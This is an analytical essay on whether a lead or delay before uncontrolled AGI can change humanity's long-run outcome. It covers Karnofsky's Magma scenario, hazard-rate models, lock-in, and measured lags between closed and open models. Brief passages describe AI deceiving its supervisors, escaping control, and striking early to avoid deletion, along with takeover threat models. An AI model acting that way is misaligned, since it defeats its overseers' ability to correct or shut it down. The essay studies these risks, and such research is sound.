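# Could a pivotal act, or any head start before uncontrolled AGI, change the long-run outcome?

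## The question and the terms it needs

Most research on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is about how a developer can make its own system safe. Even if one developer succeeds, other companies and governments will keep working on theirs, some with less care, and one of them may eventually produce a system that escapes human control. The question is whether anything people do between the first safe system and the uncontrolled one can change the long-run outcome, or only delay it.

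The problem would remain even if making AI safe took little extra effort. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and has since joined the AI company Anthropic, considered a case in which a safe system takes only about a tenth more effort to build than an equally powerful dangerous one. He still found the prospect nerve-wracking, because so many developers might try to build such systems and any of them could skip the extra work.

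### Terms

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work, including planning and research, at least as well as skilled people. Karnofsky instead uses the term "transformative AI" for systems that could automate the work people do to advance science and technology. The two ideas are close enough to treat as one here.

An aligned system tries to do what its operators intend, which may still lead to bad results if their aims are bad. An AGI is uncontrolled if it pursues aims that nobody authorised and its makers can no longer correct it or switch it off. This definition excludes a faulty system that its makers can still shut down and repair, and an AGI that faithfully carries out a criminal's orders.

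Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Its speed determines how much the first AGI can do before others are built. A commenter on the *AI Risk Microdynamics Survey*, a questionnaire on an online forum, thought the first AGI will probably be too weak to either secure the world or overpower it unless takeoff is very fast. The commenter expected that systems strong enough to overpower humanity would then follow within days or years.

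The interim period runs from the first deployment of an aligned AGI to the arrival of the first uncontrolled one. The long-run outcome is humanity's situation after the danger ends, whether it ends well or badly.

### Karnofsky's scenario

Karnofsky gave the question its most concrete form in 2022. He imagined that the decisive events come soon, in a world otherwise much like today's, and asked what particular actors should do. The main actor is a fictional company, Magma, whose name he took from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. Magma has good reason to think that it can build transformative AI within a year by training a model on many tasks and rewarding whatever human judges approve of. It also has a lead of between six months and two years before there is much chance that anyone else deploys something comparable.

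Alongside Magma, Karnofsky imagines IAIA, an International AI Agency whose name alludes to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It could be anything from a private non-profit to a treaty-backed body. IAIA monitors AI projects around the world and tries to censure or shut down the dangerous ones. Its main asset is informal legitimacy. It employs the best experts, and governments generally follow its advice. Karnofsky assumes that Magma and IAIA both mean well and see each other as well-meaning. He admits that this is optimistic, and that if they trusted each other less, IAIA might end up working against Magma.

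Magma has to weigh two dangers. Action risk is the danger that Magma's own system turns out misaligned. The training method rewards what looks good to a supervisor, so a system can earn reward by deceiving the supervisor as well as by doing the job. Magma might therefore unwittingly produce an AI that disempowers humanity at the first real opportunity. Inaction risk is the danger that Magma holds back and someone else, perhaps less careful, deploys a misaligned system. Abstaining removes only the action risk. Karnofsky therefore says Magma should aim both to avoid a catastrophe from its own systems and to lower the odds that others cause one.

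He divides what follows into three phases, with the warning that their boundaries could be fuzzy in practice.

Phase 1 lasts until an AI system is both transformative and reliably aligned. Magma spends this phase mainly on alignment. It also tightens its security, because a thief could steal a system by copying its trained parameters, and a system still in development might try to escape. It seeks deals with rival companies, including mergers, that would reduce the pressure to race. It shares information that helps others be careful, such as evidence about the size of the danger, but is much more guarded with anything that would help a reckless rival catch up. IAIA monitors the other projects and presses them to take precautions.

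Phase 2 begins when Magma can be confident that some of its systems are both very powerful and unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Less cautious developers are still a threat, but Magma's systems can now help align their own successors, find and repair weaknesses in the world's computers, look for signs of dangerous AI, and help IAIA check whether others keep their agreements. Karnofsky also suggests that Magma could offer some of its products only to states that accept monitoring. He hopes for a self-reinforcing process in which safe systems come out first, people adopt them widely because they do not look dangerous, and the resources this brings in are used to build a stronger generation of safe systems.

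Karnofsky gives several reasons why this might fail. Alignment methods that worked on earlier systems may stop working on more advanced ones. Reckless developers may invest more and pull ahead, or dangerous systems may do catastrophic damage even if safe systems have several times their resources. In that case, he would have IAIA urge governments to suppress dangerous AI projects by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and credible threats of military force. As a last resort, he can imagine Magma and IAIA favouring taking a real risk on a system of doubtful alignment rather than standing by while others deploy theirs.

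In Phase 3, misaligned AI is no longer a major threat, but Karnofsky thinks some individuals and governments could still use advanced technology to seize power and lock in a bad future. So even complete success in Phase 2 would remove one possible catastrophe without guaranteeing a good long-run outcome.

Phase 2 is the interim period. It can be shorter than Magma's lead because Magma uses up part of that lead working on alignment. A company that is twelve months ahead and needs nine months to make its system safe has three left. But Magma also keeps trying to stay ahead, so Karnofsky expects that events could take longer to play out than the initial lead would suggest. The period could also continue after a rival catches up, with two careful developers instead of one, if the rival's system is aligned too.

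Magma could also end the period itself. Karnofsky dislikes talk of "solving" the alignment problem, because he expects a series of such problems, for systems of different capability. Magma's confidence in Phase 2 covers only the systems it has tested. If it builds a stronger one to stay ahead, it faces action risk again, and that system might become the first uncontrolled AGI.

### How the period could matter

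Karnofsky hopes that at any given moment the cautious actors can together "contain" the incautious ones, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned systems or by stopping such systems from causing a catastrophe once they are loose. Either would change the long-run outcome if it lasted.

The interim period would end the danger if nobody could build and release an uncontrolled AGI afterwards. Proposed ways to achieve this include a pivotal act, which is a single decisive step that someone takes with the help of a powerful AI, and an enforceable agreement between states. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a later plan for a developer again called Magma, ranks a long coordinated pause as the best ending, if developers can achieve one. Failing that, Magma could build AI researchers at least as capable and trustworthy as its human staff and leave the rest of the work to them. If it can do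 neither, the plan says it should give up its place among the leaders, partly because such a large sacrifice would make its warnings more credible. Of the plan's three endings, only the pause directly stops other developers from building AGI. AI researchers inside Magma would protect people outside it only if they produced something that others adopted, such as better safety methods or defences against later dangerous systems.

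The alternative is a world that can withstand an uncontrolled AGI. Somebody still builds one and it escapes, but it fails to do irreparable harm, because people have used the interim to strengthen whatever it would attack and because many aligned systems are working against it. The first AI to break away may also be a weak one, which would make it easier to withstand. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* gives several reasons why a misaligned system might move too early. If it expects its developer to delete it, it may prefer a poor chance of success to certain defeat. It may also overrate its strength, or want something well short of global power. A failed attempt would put people on their guard, but it would be weak evidence about how they would fare against a stronger system a few years later.

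Prevention has to reach every developer who could build an AGI, and a single lapse may undo it. A resilient world can survive lapses, but its defences have to keep improving for as long as the attackers do. In both cases, the work done in the interim period has to last after the period ends, and the first doubt is whether it can.

### The sceptical answer

Sceptics think the interim period would bring about neither result and would only delay the catastrophe. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd (2024) gives one argument for this view. He expects the first AGIs to take orders from particular people, partly because obedience looks easier to build than good values, and partly because the people who run AI projects like power. He also expects a fairly slow takeoff, in which an early AGI has no overwhelming means of stopping its rivals. It would have to sabotage their projects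 by breaking into their software, then watch for new ones. Such an attempt could fail or escalate into nuclear war, and the people in charge may not dare to try it.

So more and more groups own an AGI that can improve itself, and eventually one owner orders its AGI to secretly build up its intelligence and its factories, then attack. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the others, although all would do better if all cooperated. In his version, the players meet only once, their number keeps growing, and whoever attacks first probably wins.

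The attacker in this story is an aligned AGI with a vicious owner, so it does not meet the definition of an uncontrolled AGI. The argument still applies, because an AGI that had escaped its makers could hide and build in the same way, without waiting for anyone's order.

One reader objected that two of Herd's premises conflict. If the first attack wins, a well-meaning group could make the first move and stop all rival projects, so stopping them cannot be as hard as Herd claims. If it is that hard, the attacker cannot stop them either, and somebody will build a new AGI and displace the attacker. Herd conceded that the same capabilities would serve both purposes. He argued instead that decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction and put off acting, so the worst actor tends to go first.

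That is a weaker claim than the one he started with, because it depends on how a few people behave under pressure. After the discussion, Herd came to think that the first groups with AGI would probably try to halt its spread, even at some risk, and he hoped they would enforce a moratorium with as little violence as possible. He also accepted that a handful of AGIs under a few governments might coexist for a while, as nine nuclear powers have so far, though not indefinitely. The sceptical answer now holds only if AGI keeps spreading, attack keeps its advantage over defence, and the careful owners fail to act while they can. If any of these conditions turns out false, the interim period could decide the outcome.

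### Where AI stands in late 2026

AI systems now do some intellectual work that no one had managed before. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed the proof with the company's model Claude. Two organisations reviewed it and were confident that it is correct, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. Nobody has settled whether such systems are AGI. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, both said in September that AGI had arrived, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither offered a definition or a test. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, evidently disagrees with them, since Inc.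 Russia reports that he has raised his estimate of the chance of AGI before 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's and Google's own records that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work at those companies than the best-known forecasts imply.

Some of the warnings come from inside the labs. In a podcast episode with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, said that humanity was handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible, but he still gave roughly even odds that things would go well. He also rejected the common belief that every developer would like to slow down and races only because the others do. If he is right, some of Magma's rivals would not want a mutual slowdown even if Magma offered one.

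## When a delay changes the long-run outcome

Suppose a careful developer like Magma, or an agreement between governments, delays uncontrolled AGI by three years. Whether this changes the long-run outcome depends mostly on how the danger changes afterwards. If the danger stays the same every year, a catastrophe will eventually happen, and the delay only postpones it. If the danger shrinks fast enough, a catastrophe may never happen, and the initial delay can improve the chance of avoiding one.

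### The hazard rate

The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens at time t, given that it has not happened yet. The chance of reaching year T without a catastrophe is

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

The integral is the total hazard between now and year T. A total of 1 leaves a 37 per cent chance of survival, a total of 5 leaves less than 1 per cent, and the chance falls towards zero as the total grows without limit. So the chance of surviving for ever is above zero only if the total hazard over all future time is finite. Statisticians sometimes call this chance the "cure fraction", according to *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a review of statistics on human lifespans.

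Nobody has measured the hazard from uncontrolled AGI, so the numbers here are only illustrations. If the chance of catastrophe is a constant 5 per cent each year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. If the first three years are free of risk, it rises to 0.95 to the power of 97, or about 0.7 per cent. The chance of surviving for ever is zero either way. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) explains in its summary of the mathematics that under a constant hazard, the chance of surviving a further period doesn't depend on how long one has already survived. The three safe years therefore don't improve people's prospects once they are over.

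Now suppose the hazard starts at 5 per cent a year and halves every ten years because defences keep improving, so that h(t) = 0.05 × 2^(−t/10). The total hazard over all future time is 0.05 × 10 / ln 2, or about 0.72, which leaves a 49 per cent chance of surviving for ever. *Survival Strategies* (2008) converts an endless future with falling risk into a number of years at the initial risk, here about 14. Three years are a large part of 14, but a negligible part of the endless run of equally dangerous years in the constant case.

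| Illustrative case | Total hazard | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard starts at 5% a year and halves every ten years | 0.72 | 49% |
| Three-year delay, defences improve meanwhile | 0.59 | 56% |
| No delay, but half the starting hazard | 0.36 | 70% |
| Three-year delay, defences start improving only afterwards | 0.72 | 49% |

Both delays in the table last three years. In the one that helps, people spend that time improving their defences, so the hazard has already fallen to about 4 per cent when the danger begins. In the other, the hazard starts at 5 per cent and only then begins to fall. A ten-year delay with steady improvement would do as much good as halving the starting hazard.

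The hazard of extinction may never fall. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models growth driven by transformative AI as raising the hazard unless somebody acts to reduce it. In one version, the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, so steady exponential growth adds the same amount to it every year. Another version caps the hazard, but a hazard that levels off anywhere above zero still adds up to an infinite total over time.

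### The number of projects

A single hazard rate doesn't show how many people are creating the danger. If 100 independent projects each have a 1 per cent chance of ending in disaster, the chance that all of them avoid it is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37 per cent. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) applies the same multiplication to civilisations that face several independent threats. If nothing is known about the chance of surviving each threat, so that every value from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, the chance of surviving ten of them is about one in a thousand.

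The 63 per cent figure is the same whether the 100 projects run over five years or fifty. But if a delay gives another 100 groups time to start projects, the figure rises to 87 per cent. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a similar problem, in which actors each have some chance of ending their civilisation. One example civilisation has even odds of lasting 600 years if the number of actors stays fixed, but only about 190 years if that number grows by 1 per cent a year.

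The projects may not be independent. If they all use the same training method, and that method has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, the chance of disaster stays near 1 per cent however many projects there are. But real projects also differ in how careful they are. If 99 of them reduce their risk to 0.1 per cent each and one careless project has a 50 per cent chance of disaster, the overall chance is still about 55 per cent, nearly all of it from the careless project.

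### State risks and transition risks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which grow with the time spent in a state, from transition risks, which come from moving into a new state and do not generally depend on how long the move takes. He also calls transition risks step risks. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives an asteroid impact as an example of a state risk, because the chance of one grows with every year people spend without a way to deflect asteroids. It gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk.

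That fits Karnofsky's action risk, the danger from Magma's own system. His inaction risk is a state risk, because other developers keep making their own attempts and the danger from them adds up over the years.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, mentions a simple model by Binder in which a developer's chance of a successful launch improves while it waits, but a background danger may strike in the meantime. The best time to launch is when the yearly percentage increase in the chance of success has fallen to the yearly risk from the background danger.

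Suppose the chance x that a launch goes wrong falls by a tenth each year. Waiting another year then raises the chance of success by about 0.1x / (1 − x) of its current value. With a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, the developer should wait until x is about 1 per cent. If careless rivals raise the background hazard to 5 per cent a year, it should launch when x is still one in three.

The model assumes that a successful launch ends the background danger. If rivals could still release an uncontrolled AGI afterwards, the developer would have taken an enormous risk for a much smaller gain. So the case for launching early depends on what an aligned AGI could do to stop them.

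A delay can also prolong humanity's exposure to dangers unrelated to AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that an aligned superintelligence could reduce most other threats to humanity, including engineered diseases. Postponing it therefore tends to lower total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined.

### The time of perils

Philosophers have long debated whether overall existential risk will ever fall. This is the risk of human extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's prospects. According to the time of perils hypothesis, the risk is unusually high now but will become very low if people get through the present period.

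The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, he blames a gap between humanity's power and its wisdom, which he hopes people can close. Carl Shulman, quoted in the EA Forum's *Time of perils*, expects the yearly risk to approach zero within a few centuries. He thinks wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters, and cheap detection and sterilisation will protect them from biological threats.

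In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) thinks that the arguments for such a fall are weak and that a great deal depends on it. He starts with a model in which every century carries the same risk and each century of human life has the same value. Removing all the risk from the present century is then worth exactly one extra century, whether the risk was high or low. This matches the example with a constant 5 per cent risk, where three safe years were worth exactly three years.

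Thorstad then considers a risk that falls after a time of perils. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent per century during the perils, and somebody can reduce this century's risk by a tenth. If the perils last two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.1 per cent per century, that reduction is worth about 16 centuries of human life. If the later risk is 1 per cent, it is worth only 1.6 centuries. If the perils last fifty centuries, it is worth about a tenth of a century. He compares this to a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on reducing it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

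Thorstad examines three reasons to expect risk to fall. He finds the argument from growing wisdom short on detail. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but he doubts that a few colonists on Mars could stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth. He takes Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument more seriously. It holds that societies spend more on safety as they get richer, until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that technology, more than consumption, causes the risks that worry people most. He also doubts that countries would spend enough, since each would prefer to leave the cost to others. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* attributes Aschenbrenner's result to the assumption that safety research reduces risk exponentially, and fast enough.

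But Thorstad leaves out the argument that matters most here, that AI itself could end the time of perils, for example by placing civilisation under a single body able to manage the risks. He says it raises too many questions for one paper. He is also disputing the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, and a delay could be well worth having even if that claim is false. His remaining objection is that anyone who counts on a falling hazard should explain what will make it fall.

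### Dealing from a deck of cards

*Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the analogy of a deck of cards to distinguish events that decide the long-run outcome from events that only precede it. Red aces represent good superintelligences and black aces represent bad ones. The deck has many other cards, and dealing continues until an ace or some other card stops it.

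Dealing 1 per cent more slowly does not change which ace comes up first. If red aces turn up at a rate of g per year and black ones at a rate of b, the chance that a red one comes first is g / (g + b). Halving the dealing speed halves both rates, so this chance stays the same. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10 per cent red to 90 per cent red would make an enormous difference, even though it would not end the game. A joker that permanently kept any ace from coming up would also make an enormous difference, though not necessarily a good one.

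Arbital's example of an event that changes the long-run odds is an AI that copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them 10,000 times faster. They would still have to solve the alignment problem, and they might fail, but they could spend centuries of working time on it without hurrying. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis would not count.

By Arbital's strict standard, raising the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent would be highly desirable but not pivotal, because the game would still be much the same. A rise from 49 to 56 per cent, like that from the useful three-year delay, would presumably not be pivotal either. But it would be a real change in the long-run outcome, and a large one given what is at stake.

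The comparison also assumes that the deck stays the same during a delay. That is reasonable if the delay slows safety research as much as everything else. But if only the most dangerous work stops, people can use the time for safety research that lowers the risk of catastrophe.

### What a delay can buy

Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, a forecast of rapid AI progress, now argue for such a delay. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that postponing superintelligence would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems it raises. Larsen wants to spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one year.

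The value of a year's delay may depend on when it comes. Bostrom expects safety research to make only moderate progress before AGI exists, because researchers cannot yet study the systems that matter. Once they have such a system, he expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months and fast progress for about another year. He then expects the pace to return to its earlier level for several years before becoming very slow. If he is right, Magma would gain far more from holding back a finished system for a year than from starting a year later. The early months of the interim period could be worth more than all the later ones. But Bostrom assumed this pattern for his model and did not measure it.

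In many of the cases Bostrom considers, the best pause after AGI becomes available is a few months or a few years. He counts only the interests of people alive today, though. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill most of them, so each day of delay could mean many preventable deaths. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work, which took future generations into account, found that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's new paper as mostly in favour of rushing towards superintelligence, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances.

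Bostrom also lists ways a pause could make matters worse. Work could continue in secret or move to less scrupulous developers. Hardware and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends and people have had no chance to get used to weaker systems. In either case, the hazard after the pause would be higher than without one, which could cancel the benefit.

A delay that leaves the final outcome the same still has value, because people get to live through the extra years. Three more years for eight billion people come to 24 billion years of life. Ord makes the reverse point in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, that if faster progress also brings the end of humanity a year closer, people lose a year at today's quality of life. In Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the value of the future is the area under a curve that shows how good things are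 at each moment. A pure delay adds a strip as wide as the delay, while a lasting fall in the hazard could add much of the area that would otherwise have been lost.

### What makes a change last

Most improvements fade because governments change, treaties lapse, and a defence that works against one generation of AI may fail against the next. In *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill asks how long a change would persist and whether it would have happened anyway. In a comment on *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, he also distinguishes making civilisation last longer from making it better on average while it lasts. An arrangement that kept out uncontrolled AGI for ever but also kept a tyrant in power would achieve only the first.

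Lock-in is the usual term for a change that becomes extremely hard to reverse. Karnofsky admitted in *Weak point in "most important century"* that his case for it was "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) develops the case in more detail. It defines a feature of the long-term future as locked in once most of the uncertainty about it disappears. Human extinction would qualify, and so would a permanent ban on some weapon that an institution could enforce.

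"AGI and Lock-In" argues that AGI would remove several of the reasons why human institutions have not lasted. An institution could store its aims digitally, keep many copies in different places and correct any errors, so that only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack would erase them. AI systems that do not age could carry out those aims. If some of them began to drift from their instructions, the institution could reset them, or run many copies and follow the majority. If it already had overwhelming economic and military power, it could also watch everyone else closely enough to stop them building dangerous weapons or a rival institution. According to the paper, such an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's major powers agreed to it.

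This is a claim about what is possible, and they say little about how likely it is. It also depends on solving the alignment problem, which they admit nobody has done yet. The same methods could preserve bad values just as well as good ones.

Such an institution would not have to be perfect from the start. A dominant power might first aim to stay stable for a few decades, use them to prepare for a few centuries, and so on, reducing its hazard rate (its yearly chance of collapse) over time. Suppose an agreement against uncontrolled AGI has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing in its first decade, and the chance halves every decade after that. It then has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever. If the chance stays at 10 per cent per decade, the agreement has only a 35 per cent chance of lasting a century.

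Even a successful ban can end because of people outside it, unless its enforcers have overwhelming power. Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was largely isolated. According to Finnveden and his co-authors, the Japanese government took up firearms again after an American fleet arrived in 1853, presumably because it feared a conflict with well-armed foreigners.

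## How long the interim period could last

A three-year delay is simple to calculate with, but no developer today appears to have a lead nearly that long. On public tests, the leading companies are within a few months of one another, and the best downloadable models are roughly three to eight months behind them.

The lead is only a rough guide to how long the interim period will last, because alignment work uses up part of the lead and the period can continue after the lead ends. But the lead is measurable, and it limits how long the leader can count on being the only one with AGI.

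### The lead over other companies

The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that in October OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared the top score of 169, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. The top score was 150 when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so Google's three-point gap is about two months of progress at the recent pace. Positions can also change quickly, as Google's newest model had scored only 157 a few weeks before Argon.

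These companies got similar results without access to one another's trained models. They hire from the same pool of researchers and read many of the same papers. Once one company shows that something can be done, the others know where to focus. A second AGI could therefore appear soon after the first even if nobody published or stole anything.

Karnofsky's hypothetical AI company, Magma, is six months to two years ahead of its nearest rival. By Epoch's measure, no real company has that large a lead, unless it is keeping a much stronger model private.

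### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publishing the weights gives up those options permanently. If someone published the weights of an AGI, the number of people who could alter it carelessly would suddenly rise.

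Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones. For each day from January to late May 2026, they took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch had found for 2023 to 2025.

This method favours open models, because it counts one as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of random resamplings of the test data. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag grows to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

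In a newer comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) used a different index and measured each open model's lag from the first day a public closed model had matched its score. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind. It was still the best open model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind at its release in 2024, so these figures show no steady narrowing.

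The true gap may be larger. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although some outside testers may run open models through hosting services that make them perform worse. Doubling Epoch's estimate of four months gives eight months, which is also what the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found for one leading open model, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

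Developers can also stop publishing their models' weights. Meta has moved from the open Llama models to a closed one, Muse Spark. The Japanese site @IT reports in *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* that, according to the analyst firm RedMonk, the wait between announcing a model and publishing its weights has generally grown, increasingly for commercial reasons. If the main open developers stopped publishing weights before they reached AGI, the interim period could last much longer than the present lag.

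### The lag in hacking skills

General scores may not reflect differences in the skills that matter most for safety. In July 2026, AISI tested hacking skills on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, did about as well as closed models four months older. AISI also tested models on a simulated attack on a company network, which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a closed model almost seven months older. In 2025, AISI had found that open models lagged closed ones by six to ten months, so the gap seemed to be shrinking.

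But two closed models had made unusually large advances in April, and AISI warned that its result did not show whether open models would repeat them. Moonshot released Kimi K3 that July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the leading American models in a web coding test, after American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead.

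Kimi K3 was still well behind the strongest American models at hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between steps 28 and 29 for the strongest American models. It did complete the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, but the simulated network had no active defenders, so a real and well-defended one would be harder. Kimi K3 also tried to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks, and never gained full control of the target. The strongest closed models did so about half the time.

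Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3, the best open model by October, six to seven months behind the best closed models. It nearly matched the closed models from April, but the best closed models had improved since then. The gap that AISI saw narrowing in July had apparently stopped narrowing, though Epoch and AISI use different tests, and some of Epoch's scores are based on only a few tests.

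### From months to capability

How much a four-month lag matters depends on how fast AI is improving. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they would take a skilled person. If that length doubles every four months, a follower four months behind can handle four-hour tasks when the leader can handle eight-hour ones. A follower eight months behind can handle two-hour tasks.

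Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, campaigns for open models and has fitted trends to METR's data. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla found that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, and that the length of tasks models can handle doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. On those figures, open models now handle tasks a little over half as long as closed models do, and would catch up in about eleven months. The measurements from Epoch and Raschka give little reason to expect that.

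For hacking alone, the research firm Lyptus found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and a lag of 5.7 months, which is again one doubling. All these comparisons also depend on how much text a model may process on each attempt. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that when Lyptus let one model process ten million tokens (small pieces of text) instead of two million, the length of the tasks it could complete rose from about 3 hours to 10.5. At the rate Lyptus measured, an equal gain would take about ten months of progress. A follower with an older model could make up for a long lag by processing more tokens on each attempt, at least against a leader that didn't do the same.

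### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Training a model to a given level of skill takes less computation every year, because developers find better methods and data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. That estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data.

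An analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) got much higher figures for 2023 to 2025, with later stages of training included. For each of several scores on a general test, its author found the models that had reached the score with less computation than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. On the median line, the computation needed fell 16-fold a year. An average weighted towards the lines the author trusted most gave a fall of about 60-fold a year. The author expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, but thought anything from 2-fold to 200-fold was plausible.

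One reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* called these figures overestimates, partly because developers tune newer models to the tests. Newer models are also more likely to have learned to reason at length before they answer, which can improve their scores but requires more computation each time someone uses them. The author replied that a new training method is the sort of progress the estimate should include. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the yearly fall at several-fold, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

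Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to train when it first appears, and that computation itself stays at the same price.

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost after one year | Cost after four years | Time until it costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $333 million | $12 million | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | $167 million | $770,000 | 2.6 years |
| 20-fold | $50 million | $6,250 | 1.5 years |
| 60-fold | $17 million | $77 | 1.1 years |

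The highest rates cannot last for four years, because nobody will be able to train a billion-dollar system for $77 by then. Developers also have to pay for staff, data and failed experiments, and these costs may not fall as fast. The one-year figures are easier to believe. After a year, only large companies and governments could afford the system if its cost had fallen 3-fold, but many smaller companies could if it had fallen 60-fold.

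Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch's index less than six months after GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative.

Epoch also suspects that most of the gain comes from better training data rather than new algorithms. Followers can get such data from the leader by training their own models on its model's answers, which is called distillation. In July the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were doing this improperly, according to @IT. A follower that depends on distillation can keep up only as long as the leader lets outsiders use its best model.

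### Whether falling costs help defenders

Falling costs also help the leader. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that more efficient training brings a given capability within reach of more people, but also lets every developer build something better with the same budget. The developers who spend the most therefore tend to reach each new capability first, including the dangerous ones, and can use the time before others catch up to prepare defences. Events since then fit this argument fairly well. Open models have kept reaching levels that closed models passed some months earlier, while the best closed models have kept improving.

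For defence, the spread of a given capability usually matters more than the leader's further progress. An AI that can help someone make a dangerous virus remains just as dangerous after the leader has built a much better AI. The better system protects people only if someone has used it to develop vaccines or detectors and these are in place. AISI similarly describes the lag of open models in hacking as time for defenders to prepare. A four-month lead helps little if a weakness takes a year to fix.

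The leader's progress matters more when two systems compete directly, as when one searches a network for an intruder and the other tries to stay hidden. An aligned AGI that has had an extra year to improve might win most such contests. But AGI is itself a fixed level of capability, and as more people reach it, more people could lose control of one.

### Leaks and theft

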